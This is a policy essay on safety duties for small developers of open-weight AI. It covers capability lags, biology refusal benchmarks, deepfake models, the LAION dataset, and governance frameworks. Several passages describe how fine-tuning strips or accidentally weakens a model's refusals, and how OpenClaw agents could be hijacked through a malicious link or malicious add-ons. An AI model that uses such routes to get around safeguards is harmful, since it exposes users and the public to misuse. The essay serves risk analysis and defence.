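California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, shows what can happen when lawmakers overlook who controls the software. It requires operating-system providers to ask users for their age or birth date at account setup and to pass their age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run the accounts, but many versions of Linux have no central accounts, and small groups of volunteers maintain some of them. The law also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app.

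Open-source organisations and developers objected that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state. Legislators responded with AB 1856, a bill to revise the law. According to Slater, the revised text covers complete consumer products but not their components. It also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

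The revision solves the volunteers' problem, but a licence is only a rough guide to who has control. The revised wording would also exempt a rich company that distributed an open-source operating system with its own user accounts, though the company could easily ask for a birth date. Exempting projects that don't run user accounts would have followed the principle more closely. Slater adds that open-source developers won changes here because they had the technical and legal expertise to take part in the legislative process, which many small projects lack.

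### Copies, private power and other hosts

Critics of platform duties point out that removing a model does little to limit access to it. GPT-4chan was still available after Hugging Face blocked it, and the controversy had made it famous. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Much of the harm from sexual deepfake models may come from casual users, some of whom will give up if the model is harder to get. But a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous if even one capable person keeps a copy, so taking it down later achieves little. For the most dangerous models, therefore, nearly all of a platform's useful work comes before publication.

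Manual checks before publication are expensive, and Hugging Face hosts too many models for its staff to examine each one. The platform could hold back only those whose uploaders gave a worrying answer on the upload form, and send them to a specialist. Choosing models for review by popularity would work poorly, because a dangerous model could easily be among the many that hardly anyone downloads.

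Platform duties also give private companies more power over research. Hugging Face's staff decided internally what to do about GPT-4chan, and no outside body could review the decision. Kilcher accepted that it was their website, but others in the thread objected. One firm, Cynthia Systems, raised competition law and free speech, and said it would make more backup copies of controversial models. Hugging Face did give its reasons in public and keep the discussion open, which is more than many platforms do. A law could require published rules, written reasons and an independent appeal. It should be careful with fines, because platforms will delete too many models if they face large penalties for hosting bad ones and none for deleting good ones.

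Users may also move to hosts with fewer rules. Some did in 2022, when they got GPT-4chan from the Internet Archive and torrents, but its download figures don't include those copies, so the size of the shift is unknown. Determined people will always find another host, but most developers probably won't bother, because their software downloads from Hugging Face by default and a stricter upload form wouldn't change that. The risk is greater for authors, who can quickly switch to a laxer site to avoid an awkward question on a form. Common rules for all the large hosts would give them less reason to switch, though the rules wouldn't cover torrents.

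Software foundations have a different limitation, because most small AI developers don't have one. The Apache Foundation can write a security policy for its own projects, but nobody does this for a student's fine-tuned model or for a personal account like Bingsu, despite its millions of downloads. If a company builds such a model into a product, the company has duties under European law. But if people download the model and run it themselves, the platform is the only organisation with any control.

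## How much harm can a small team's release do?

All five views depend on a guess about how much damage a small team's release can do. People who favour an exemption guess that it can do very little, while people who would tie duties to capability guess that a few releases could do a great deal. A small team could do damage by training a dangerous model from scratch, by modifying someone else's strong open-weight model, or by releasing a dataset or agent software that many people adopt. The most worrying forecasts concern modified models, but of the three best-documented cases of harm, one involves a dataset and another involves an agent.

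### Training a model from scratch

Small developers can't train a general chatbot anywhere near the frontier, even though the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, from the previous August, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If both estimates are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using less than a tenth of the compute.

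A lab with four A100 chips would still need about 160 years to repeat Moonshot's training run. If the compute needed fell by another factor of 100, the lab would need 19 months, and by then the model would be badly out of date.

Biology is different because a small lab with unusual experimental data can build something that no company offers. Training Evo 2 took far more compute than a lab with four GPUs has, but Curtis and colleagues described a leading tool that predicts the effects of mutations and can be trained on a laptop in minutes.

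### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer who modifies an existing model starts with most of its abilities, so the harm she could do depends partly on how good the best downloadable models are. Researchers usually express this as a lag, the time since a closed model first did equally well.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models, using an index designed to compare models over several years. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177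 days behind.

The lags at release show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so its averages don't suggest that the gap is closing either.

Averages over many skills are a poor guide to dangerous ones, so the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company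 network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General, American models only | Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |
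| General, average since January | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, simulated network | AISI | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking, combined index | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures have errors in both directions. Companies keep some of their strongest models private, so the true frontier is further ahead than the public one, but AISI did not tune its setup to the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks also had no defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company's. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much can change in that time. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American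 models.

The lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before anyone can download a model of the same strength. But they don't always have months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, after the fixes were public but before users had received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

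### Cheaper hardware

Downloading a model is of little use to someone who can't run it. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, matched scores the frontier had first reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more often tuned to do well on popular tests, so the practical lag may be longer.

Another way to measure progress is to hold the machine constant. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) found that the best model that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory scored 10 on an intelligence index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The index doesn't support the article's claim of a 4.7-fold rise in intelligence, because a model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10. The improvement is still very large for a laptop whose memory didn't change.

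*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of renting enough computing to reach a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. If the cost of those Firefox attacks fell at the same rate, a year later each would cost between $100 and $200. Open models are often cheaper already. AISI paid $12.50 a task for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents a task for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models solved every time.

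The best open-weight models are still too big to run on a hobbyist's computer. Beam, which the American company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501 billion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up about 250 GB, roughly twice the memory of a 128 GB laptop. A hobbyist can instead rent a server for a few hours or wait for a smaller model to become as capable.

### How often models refuse dangerous biology questions

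A capable model is less useful to an attacker if it refuses to help. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measures refusals in biology using 542 questions written by 15 specialists. Of these, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, which a model should withhold from ordinary users. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a model should discuss only with verified scientists. A model should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline.

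In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers. The share of the 398 dangerous questions that a model refused ranged from less than a tenth to nearly all. No open-weight model refused even half. Almost every model answered almost every harmless question, so a model that refuses dangerous questions can still be useful to biologists.

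Developers can train an open-weight model to be more cautious in general. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure is an average over different categories of harm, so it doesn't show how Beam would do on BioTIER's biology questions.

Part of the difference between open and closed models comes from safeguards that run on the company's servers. When Google added refusals to the service that provides Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model's refusals on BioTIER rose by almost 30%. *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 19 models in May 2026, attributes the high refusal rate of Anthropic's models mainly to the way users access them and less to the weights. If a company published those weights, the released models would lack that part of the protection. An open-weight model also can't check users' credentials, so it has to treat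 a virologist the same as anyone else.

People can remove the refusals built into an open-weight model, and AISI says that removing such safeguards is quick and cheap. Developers can also weaken them by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that training on harmless data made models refuse less often. The doctoral student could weaken her model's refusals without noticing, because she tested it only for accuracy.

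A refusal test also doesn't measure whether an answer would help anyone. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that they gave accurate guidance on laboratory work relevant to making a virus. But accurate guidance may not be enough. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which novices attempted related laboratory tasks with or without help from mid-2025 models. The help made no statistically significant difference overall. However, most people in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, so the trial had little power to detect a difference. The assisted group also showed some signs of progress on individual steps, and the models used in the trial are now well over a year old.

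### What has already gone wrong

The clearest harm from small releases comes from models built to make fake images of particular real people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute found almost 35,000 of these models available to download on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Most were on Civitai. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. Women were the targets of 96% of the models, and many of the listings signalled a sexual purpose. The people depicted ranged from film stars to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

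Nearly all of this is fine-tuning by individuals. Someone with a good gaming computer could make such a model in 15 minutes by training an open image model, such as Stable Diffusion, on about 20 photographs. The count is imperfect because it relies on how uploaders described their models, and a download doesn't prove that anyone made or shared an image. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason for most of those 15 million downloads.

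LAION, a small German non-profit, unintentionally caused harm. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions, and companies used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. The suspected entries made up less than one in a million, but anyone who had downloaded the images for the full list probably possessed illegal material.

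LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion links. It removed 2,236 links after comparing its list with those of child protection organisations, including Britain's Internet Watch Foundation. LAION calls this number an upper limit on the links that led to such images, because many were probably dead already. The repair took eight months, and LAION needed partners because volunteers who looked for the images themselves could be breaking the law. LAION also gave people a way to clean their old copies of the list, but this did not change the models that companies had already trained.

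OpenClaw grew much faster. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began it as a weekend project in November 2025. The agent runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can read email, browse the web and run commands. By the end of January 2026, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like. OpenClaw relies entirely on other companies' models, so no compute threshold would apply to it.

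OpenClaw's security did not keep up. In late January the project fixed a flaw that let an attacker take over a user's agent if the user clicked a malicious link. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 21,639 copies of OpenClaw visible online on 31 January. That doesn't mean anyone had broken into them, but agents with access to private email shouldn't usually be visible to strangers. Koi Security, a security company, checked the 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public directory and found that 341 were malicious, nearly all from what seemed to be one campaign to steal passwords and other data. In February Steinberger arranged for automatic scanning of add-ons, joined OpenAI, and said that a foundation would take over the project.

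A frontier framework would have done little in any of these cases. The deepfake makers knew what their models were for, and they would have learned nothing more by testing for dangerous capabilities. LAION needed to check its images against lists of known illegal ones before it published. OpenClaw needed safer default settings and somebody to inspect the add-ons.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of a release usually ask critics to show its marginal risk, as Kilcher did over GPT-4chan. Marginal risk is the difference in expected harm between a world with the release and the same world without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst names a specific threat, works out how bad it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then asks how much risk the release adds and how hard that added risk would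 be to defend against. They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps.

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model to write crime novels. The original refused 179 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous questions (45%), but hers refuses only 60 (15%) because the fine-tuning weakened its refusals. Her model therefore answers 119 questions that the original would not. But if people can already download another model that answers more than 90% of the questions equally well, her release adds almost nothing.

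The hobbyist's release adds little only if the models already available would serve a malicious user equally well. SecureBio found that many of the models that rarely refused were old or small, and a permissive model that knows little biology is a poor substitute for one that knows a lot. The hobbyist would add more if she started from the strongest current open-weight model and nobody else had yet weakened its refusals. She would be first for perhaps a few days, and the next person's version would then add very little to hers.

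The harms from deepfake models add up, because each model of a different woman creates another victim. By contrast, a thousand models that answer the same question about viruses are barely worse than one. A general image model can draw a film star without further training, but it wasn't trained on photographs of an Instagram user with 8,000 followers. The marginal risk to her of a model made from her photographs is therefore close to the whole risk, even if that model is one of 35,000.

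### The case that small releases add little

By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 adapted versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Nobody has traced a catastrophe to any of them.

That record is reassuring about a typical fine-tune, but less so about all of them together. When something has never happened in *n* independent tries, its probability per try is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/*n*. Here that is roughly one in 113,000 for each model, low enough that a safety review of a randomly chosen fine-tune would be a waste of time. But the same record is consistent with up to three catastrophes among the next 338,000, and it comes mostly from models much weaker than today's.

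Anyone misusing a model must also get past other defences. AI Frontiers points to banks that block payments, platforms that remove content, security companies that fix flaws and suppliers that control dangerous materials. It adds that even the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages". That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in August 2025, but it has been harder to defend for hacking since April 2026, when AISI found jumps in hacking ability that were among the largest it had ever measured, though in closed models.

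Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, is the best-supported statement of the wider case for openness. It argues that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can study and adapt. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warns against premature restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies by 2 August, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and OpenClaw. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed when Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) appeared.

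Many of the signatories make money from open models or from the chips and servers that run them, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't make it wrong. The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. The letter is mainly about large companies' models, but it helps the hobbyist indirectly. If governments allow anyone to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, they gain little by stopping her from publishing a version that writes crime novels.

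The defensive argument is strongest for software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a new vaccine takes months at best and people then have to take it, while a software company can often write a patch in days.

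### The case that many small additions matter

Critics object that marginal risk is measured against a baseline that keeps rising. Each developer compares her release with what is already available, finds that it adds little risk, and publishes it. The next developer then includes that release in his baseline. Every developer can be right about their own release while the total risk rises a great deal, and no one is responsible for the overall increase. The deepfake count reflects two and a half years of this process.

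The number of releases also makes rare accidents more likely. Small developers release hundreds of thousands of models and test hardly any for danger, while companies with frontier frameworks release few and test most of them. If one fine-tune in 100,000 combined a strong base model with an unusual and dangerous dataset, its maker would probably be an amateur or a student who didn't know it was dangerous. A scientific lab is a more likely source of such a model than a hobbyist, because it has data that nobody else has.

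Small additions can also shorten the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose an open-weight model is six months behind the frontier in hacking, and a skilled volunteer's fine-tune or agent software closes the gap by two months. Defenders would lose a third of the time they had to fix their systems. The original developer would not have tested for this unless, like OpenAI, it had tried fine-tuning the model before release.

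A flaw that is a nuisance in a program with fifty users can do much more harm once many people adopt it. Steinberger's program had at least tens of thousands of users within three months of its first version, and he could hardly have planned for that. This is a good reason to make duties grow with the number of users, but not to impose them on every volunteer at the first upload.

The critics' case is weakest on catastrophic harm, for which they have plausible mechanisms but no example. Small releases can add up to serious harm to individuals, as the 35,000 deepfake models show. That isn't evidence that fine-tunes will add up to a pandemic, because a tenth model with the same dangerous knowledge adds very little risk beyond the first.

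### Which measurements would change minds

Testing adapted models against their originals would help most in answering this question. AISI's published comparison covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as their makers released them. If AISI ran the same 70 tasks on the most popular fine-tunes of these models and found that some were several months closer to the frontier than the originals, people who think small releases add little would have to give up that claim for hacking. If none did better than the originals, critics of that view should worry less about fine-tunes and more about the original releases.

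A random sample would not rule out rare dangers. If AISI tested 300 randomly chosen adapted models and found no problem, up to 1% of adapted models could still be dangerous, or more than 3,000 of the versions that AI Frontiers counted. Testers would learn more by choosing models whose training data looked worrying, such as those trained on viruses that infect humans.

In biology, a trial could give novices the same laboratory tasks with one of three aids: an internet search, a standard open-weight model, or a version of that model fine-tuned on specialist data. If novices did clearly better with the fine-tuned model than with the standard one, that would be direct evidence of marginal risk. If a large trial with current models found no advantage, that would be good evidence for an exemption, at least until the models improved. Such trials are slow and expensive, and researchers can ethically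 test only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work.

The lag matters less than either side tends to assume. With a shorter lag, a modified model can do more damage, but anyone can also do more with the unmodified original, so the modification may add no more than before.

Civitai's ban on models of real people in May 2025, imposed under pressure from payment companies, is a natural experiment for deepfakes. If reports from victims fell afterwards, and did not fall as much for images made with other tools, the small models had caused much of the harm. If reports stayed level because users had moved to other sites or to apps that need no such model, each upload had mattered less than one would infer from its download count.

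## Which parts of a frontier framework can a small team carry out?

A small team loses control of its model when it publishes the weights, so it has to do nearly all of its safety work before then. In that period, it can carry out some version of most of the nine elements that METR counts in company frameworks, though the elements that need other people are the hardest to fit in.

### Element by element

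In principle, a small team can adopt a frontier framework's capability threshold unchanged. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model can make the threshold usable by requiring that her version do no better on questions about weapons than the original model. She can check this by running the same test on both models.

Keeping model weights secret matters only before an open release. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) applies this principle even to the largest companies. Its security rules end when a developer publishes the weights, and they exempt any model that is less capable than one people can already download. A volunteer who fine-tunes an open model therefore has little to keep secret, but a lab with a new biological model may have a lot, so it should keep the files private and limit who can copy them until it decides whether to publish.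 Both still need two-factor login after release, because somebody who takes over their account could replace the weights with a malicious file.

Deployment safeguards are of little use once people run a model on their own computers. The developer can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, check that the model's refusals survived fine-tuning, and supply a separate filter that is on by default. Users can turn the filter off, so it prevents accidents better than deliberate misuse. Nobody can add safeguards to weights that someone else has already downloaded, but the maintainer of an agent program can change the defaults for everyone who updates their copy. Steinberger, for example, could add scanning to OpenClaw months after its first version.

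For a small team, a promise to halt deployment becomes a promise not to publish the model. The developer should write down beforehand which test result would stop her from publishing, since someone who has spent months on a model can usually find a reason to excuse a borderline score. Curtis and colleagues found no developer of protein models who had done this, though it takes only a sentence. A promise to halt development matters less for a small team. Companies make it because a frontier model can be worth stealing before it is finished, but when fine-tuning takes only a week, there is little development to halt. A small team can more usefully promise to ask an expert before starting certain projects, such as training on data from viruses that infect humans.

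A small team needs outside help with capability elicitation. Samwald and colleagues expect evaluators to have a relevant doctorate, three years' experience or something comparable, and they consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. That is nearly a quarter of a typical academic project. A team without that time can compare its model with the original under identical conditions. This measures the effect of the team's changes, but not what a skilled attacker could get out of either version.

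A small team can follow a simpler testing schedule than a frontier company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a frontier company run lighter tests each time its effective compute doubles and after each later phase of training. A small team can test once before each upload and again if it changes the base model, the data or the tools the model can use.

Accountability requires at least one other person. A supervisor or fellow maintainer can read the results and ask why the developer thinks they are good enough. This is far less than an audit but much better than nothing. The developer can easily keep the promise to update the policy, because she can reread her page of rules whenever she publishes something new.

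### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is the closest thing to a ready-made small framework. It is a draft policy with blanks to fill in, meant for developers that train general-purpose models but are well behind the best ones. The developer treats its model as safe to develop and release, at least with respect to catastrophes, if three conditions all hold:

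1. The model scores below a *general capability threshold* on every chosen test of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
2. It scores below every *pre-hazard threshold*, on cheap tests of skills closer to the danger, such as correcting laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data, such as DNA sequences.

A model that can't do the easy tasks almost certainly can't do the dangerous ones, so a low score is reassuring, though a high score proves little. The developer publishes its scores with each model and consults an outside auditor every three to six months. It also works out how scores rise with training compute, to forecast when a future model might cross a threshold.

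If any of the three conditions fails, the developer must take fuller measures. It must test directly for the dangerous abilities, trying as hard as an attacker with the weights would, which can include fine-tuning the model on harmful tasks. A committee and an outside organisation review the findings. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model trained with four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It must halt further frontier development if it can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities. An outside organisation audits compliance every year.

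A volunteer can run the public benchmarks and publish the scores, but has no auditor to consult. A high score creates a larger difficulty, because the template has no step between those benchmarks and a programme that needs a committee, outside reviewers and a security team. A company might take on those duties as it grows, but a volunteer whose model crossed a threshold would in practice have to find an expert or give up the release.

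The exception for biological data makes sense because the general tests would miss the risk. A model like Evo 2 can write genomes but can't answer a history question, so it would score below every general threshold. But the exception is also broad enough to cover a model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve. It works best when it sends biological projects to a more suitable process, such as the four risk levels for managed access. METR acknowledges that biological design tools may need measures beyond the template.

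### Thresholds from 2024

METR leaves the threshold scores blank but suggests setting them below what the best models of early 2024 scored. To help developers choose, it lists scores for some models and people. The table gives a selection of these.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 or o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.7% | 91.8% | – |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 39.0% | 42.6% | – |
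| MATH (competition problems) | 76.6% | – | – |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | – | – |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 57.4% | 73.1% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in protocols) | 20% | 33% | 38.4% |

Small open models have very probably passed some of these scores. According to Epoch AI's figures, by August 2025 models that fit on one gaming graphics card had matched frontier models newer than those in METR's example. The comparison is less certain for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is smaller than the largest that fits on such a card, but developers have had another 16 months to improve small models.

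An 8-billion-parameter model also needs to exceed only one threshold to trigger the fuller measures. It is most likely to do so in mathematics or programming, where small models can reason well without remembering many facts. It may still score poorly on SimpleQA, as o1-mini did in METR's list, with 7.6%. If GPT-4o's scores were the limits, a hobbyist's model for helping with homework could need an annual audit because of its math score alone.

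Updating the general threshold every year would fix that, but the limit would then rise with the technology, whether or not the technology had become more dangerous. Critics make a similar complaint about marginal risk. It would be better to treat the two kinds of threshold differently. A developer who fine-tunes a model could replace the general threshold with a comparison against the original model. The pre-hazard thresholds could stay fixed a safe distance below the human experts' scores, which don't go out of date as the models' scores do.

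If the original model already exceeds the fixed limit, the volunteer's version adds little further risk, and the company that published the original should have run the expensive tests.

### What testing costs

Running a public test is cheap. A model performs roughly 2 × parameters operations for each token it reads, so an 8-billion-parameter model that reads 868 multiple-choice questions of about 200 tokens each uses:

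2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 868 × 200 = 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

A gaming card that manages 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in about a minute. That figure is illustrative, and a model that writes out its reasoning before each answer could take an hour or more. Tasks that need tools cost even more, though AISI's figures suggest that an open model can still do some of them for less than a dollar each. The volunteer would spend most of their time installing the software, working out why it had crashed and reading the answers.

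Writing a good test is much more expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that the WMDP datasets and tests, which measure knowledge related to dangerous science, cost more than $200,000 to make. They also found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They removed the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. A volunteer would be unlikely to notice such a flaw, let alone fix it, so small developers depend on other people to write and correct tests.

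Governments have started to publish advice on running tests. The American standards agency consulted on a draft guide to automated benchmarks until March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, an international network of government testing bodies published a best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026), which leaves out how to build a test, how to interpret the results, and adversarial testing of safeguards. Beginners most need help with interpretation, because the software reports a score, such as 61%, without indicating whether it is worrying.

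### Borrowing the original model's results

A developer who fine-tunes a model can skip most of the testing by relying on others' findings about the original model. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines known as AI 800-1, recommends a similar shortcut at the planning stage. Developers study how people have misused *proxy models*, which are released models of similar ability, and how well those models' safeguards have worked. The more a proxy differs from the developer's own model, the less confidence the developer should have in the comparison.

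Samwald and colleagues set out a stricter version for companies, which a volunteer could use even though the Code doesn't apply to him. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on suitable lightweight tests. And no known change, such as one to the safeguards, could materially raise the risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed a full assessment, and the company must know enough about it.

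A model fine-tuned to write crime novels could meet all three conditions if its refusals are intact. A version with the refusals removed fails the third condition, and one trained on virus genomes fails the first. Reading the original model's documentation and running the comparison might take half a day, far less time than assessing the model from scratch.

The method works only if someone has tested the original model properly. NIST lists 2026 government assessments of two large Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Testers concentrate on the strongest models, so a volunteer may find no results for the 8-billion-parameter model he wants to use. If a much larger model from the same family did poorly on a dangerous task, the smaller one probably would too, but he can infer very little about the smaller one if the larger one did well.

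### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested a safeguard that can survive an open release, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, one with all the data and the others with documents related to biological threats removed.

The filter had two stages. First, a program searched for words from a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. About 92% of the documents being filtered contained fewer than two of these words and were kept without further checks. The team then used a small classifier, trained to distinguish worrying biology from ordinary biology and other text, to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier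 and removed every document with two or more listed words, including a good deal of harmless science.

The classifier used only 0.83% as many operations as training the model, but the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $8,640. A lab with four H100s would need 30 days.

The filtered models scored about as badly as random guessing when the test presented each answer separately, and somewhat better when it presented all the options together. On tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

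O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still knew less about biological threats than unfiltered ones, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a rival method that suppresses knowledge after training. A volunteer who fine-tunes a filtered model on harmless text is therefore less likely to weaken its safeguard by accident.

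The protection has clear limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, so a determined person with more data could go further, though good data may be hard to get. A filtered model could still use information from a relevant scientific abstract when the team included one in the prompt, and an agent with a search engine could do the same with text it found. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The models were weak by 2025 standards, and the tests measured textbook-style knowledge, not the ability to make anything. Filtering also seems to work poorly against hateful or abusive writing, which needs no rare facts, so it would not have prevented GPT-4chan.

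A duty to filter training data suits the few small organisations that train general models from scratch. EleutherAI is one of them, but it had donated GPUs and a government partner. Most academics and volunteers start from a finished model and can't remove what it has already learned. They can choose a model trained on filtered data, if a good one exists, and filter the data they add. If the compute needed scales with the amount of text, filtering a billion-token fine-tuning set would take about five GPU-hours. Filtering doesn't suit a virology lab, because it would remove the dangerous documents the lab needs.

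### Shared tools and what developers lack

Developers can download many safety tools for free, but few of them work together. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results, including a catalogue of tools for people who build on open models. Llama Guard checks a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Presidio finds names, card numbers and other personal details in text. WalledEval bundles 35 safety benchmarks into one testing kit.

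The first obstacle they describe is the lack of common standards. Developers of open models have to assemble their own safeguards, whereas customers of a closed model usually get some built in. Datasets sort harms into different categories, so anyone combining them must relabel the examples. Many benchmarks are hard to run. New uses appear faster than people update the tools, and the law adds requirements on matters such as copyright and child abuse images.

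Volunteers cannot close some gaps, however hard they work. Most filters work only on text and only for chatbots, and mainly in English. François and colleagues found no open benchmark for child safety. Tools that recognise known abuse images need permission to use, and they miss images nobody has catalogued.

Risks are harder to predict in agent software, because harmless steps can combine to cause harm. François and colleagues give the example of a banking agent that can read balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Each ability looks safe alone, but together they could be used to move a large sum in pieces too small to set off an alarm. A maintainer can reduce this risk with cautious defaults, such as asking the user to confirm every payment, without first predicting every combination.

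The meeting focused on accidents and misuse by people with little skill, so its catalogue is not very useful for biological weapons but more useful for the harms that small releases have caused so far. Mozilla and Columbia have since launched ROOST, which builds and maintains open safety tools. One well-maintained testing kit could probably save a volunteer more time than another guide.

### How the EU and NIST reduce duties for smaller developers

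Samwald and colleagues accept that small and medium-sized firms should have simpler ways to comply, as far as is proportionate. A small firm may give oversight of risk to one board member instead of a board committee, and its board can review the safety process periodically instead of having an internal audit function. It may also write a less detailed report on its model. It can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluators and with monitoring after release, though the office doesn't have to provide it.

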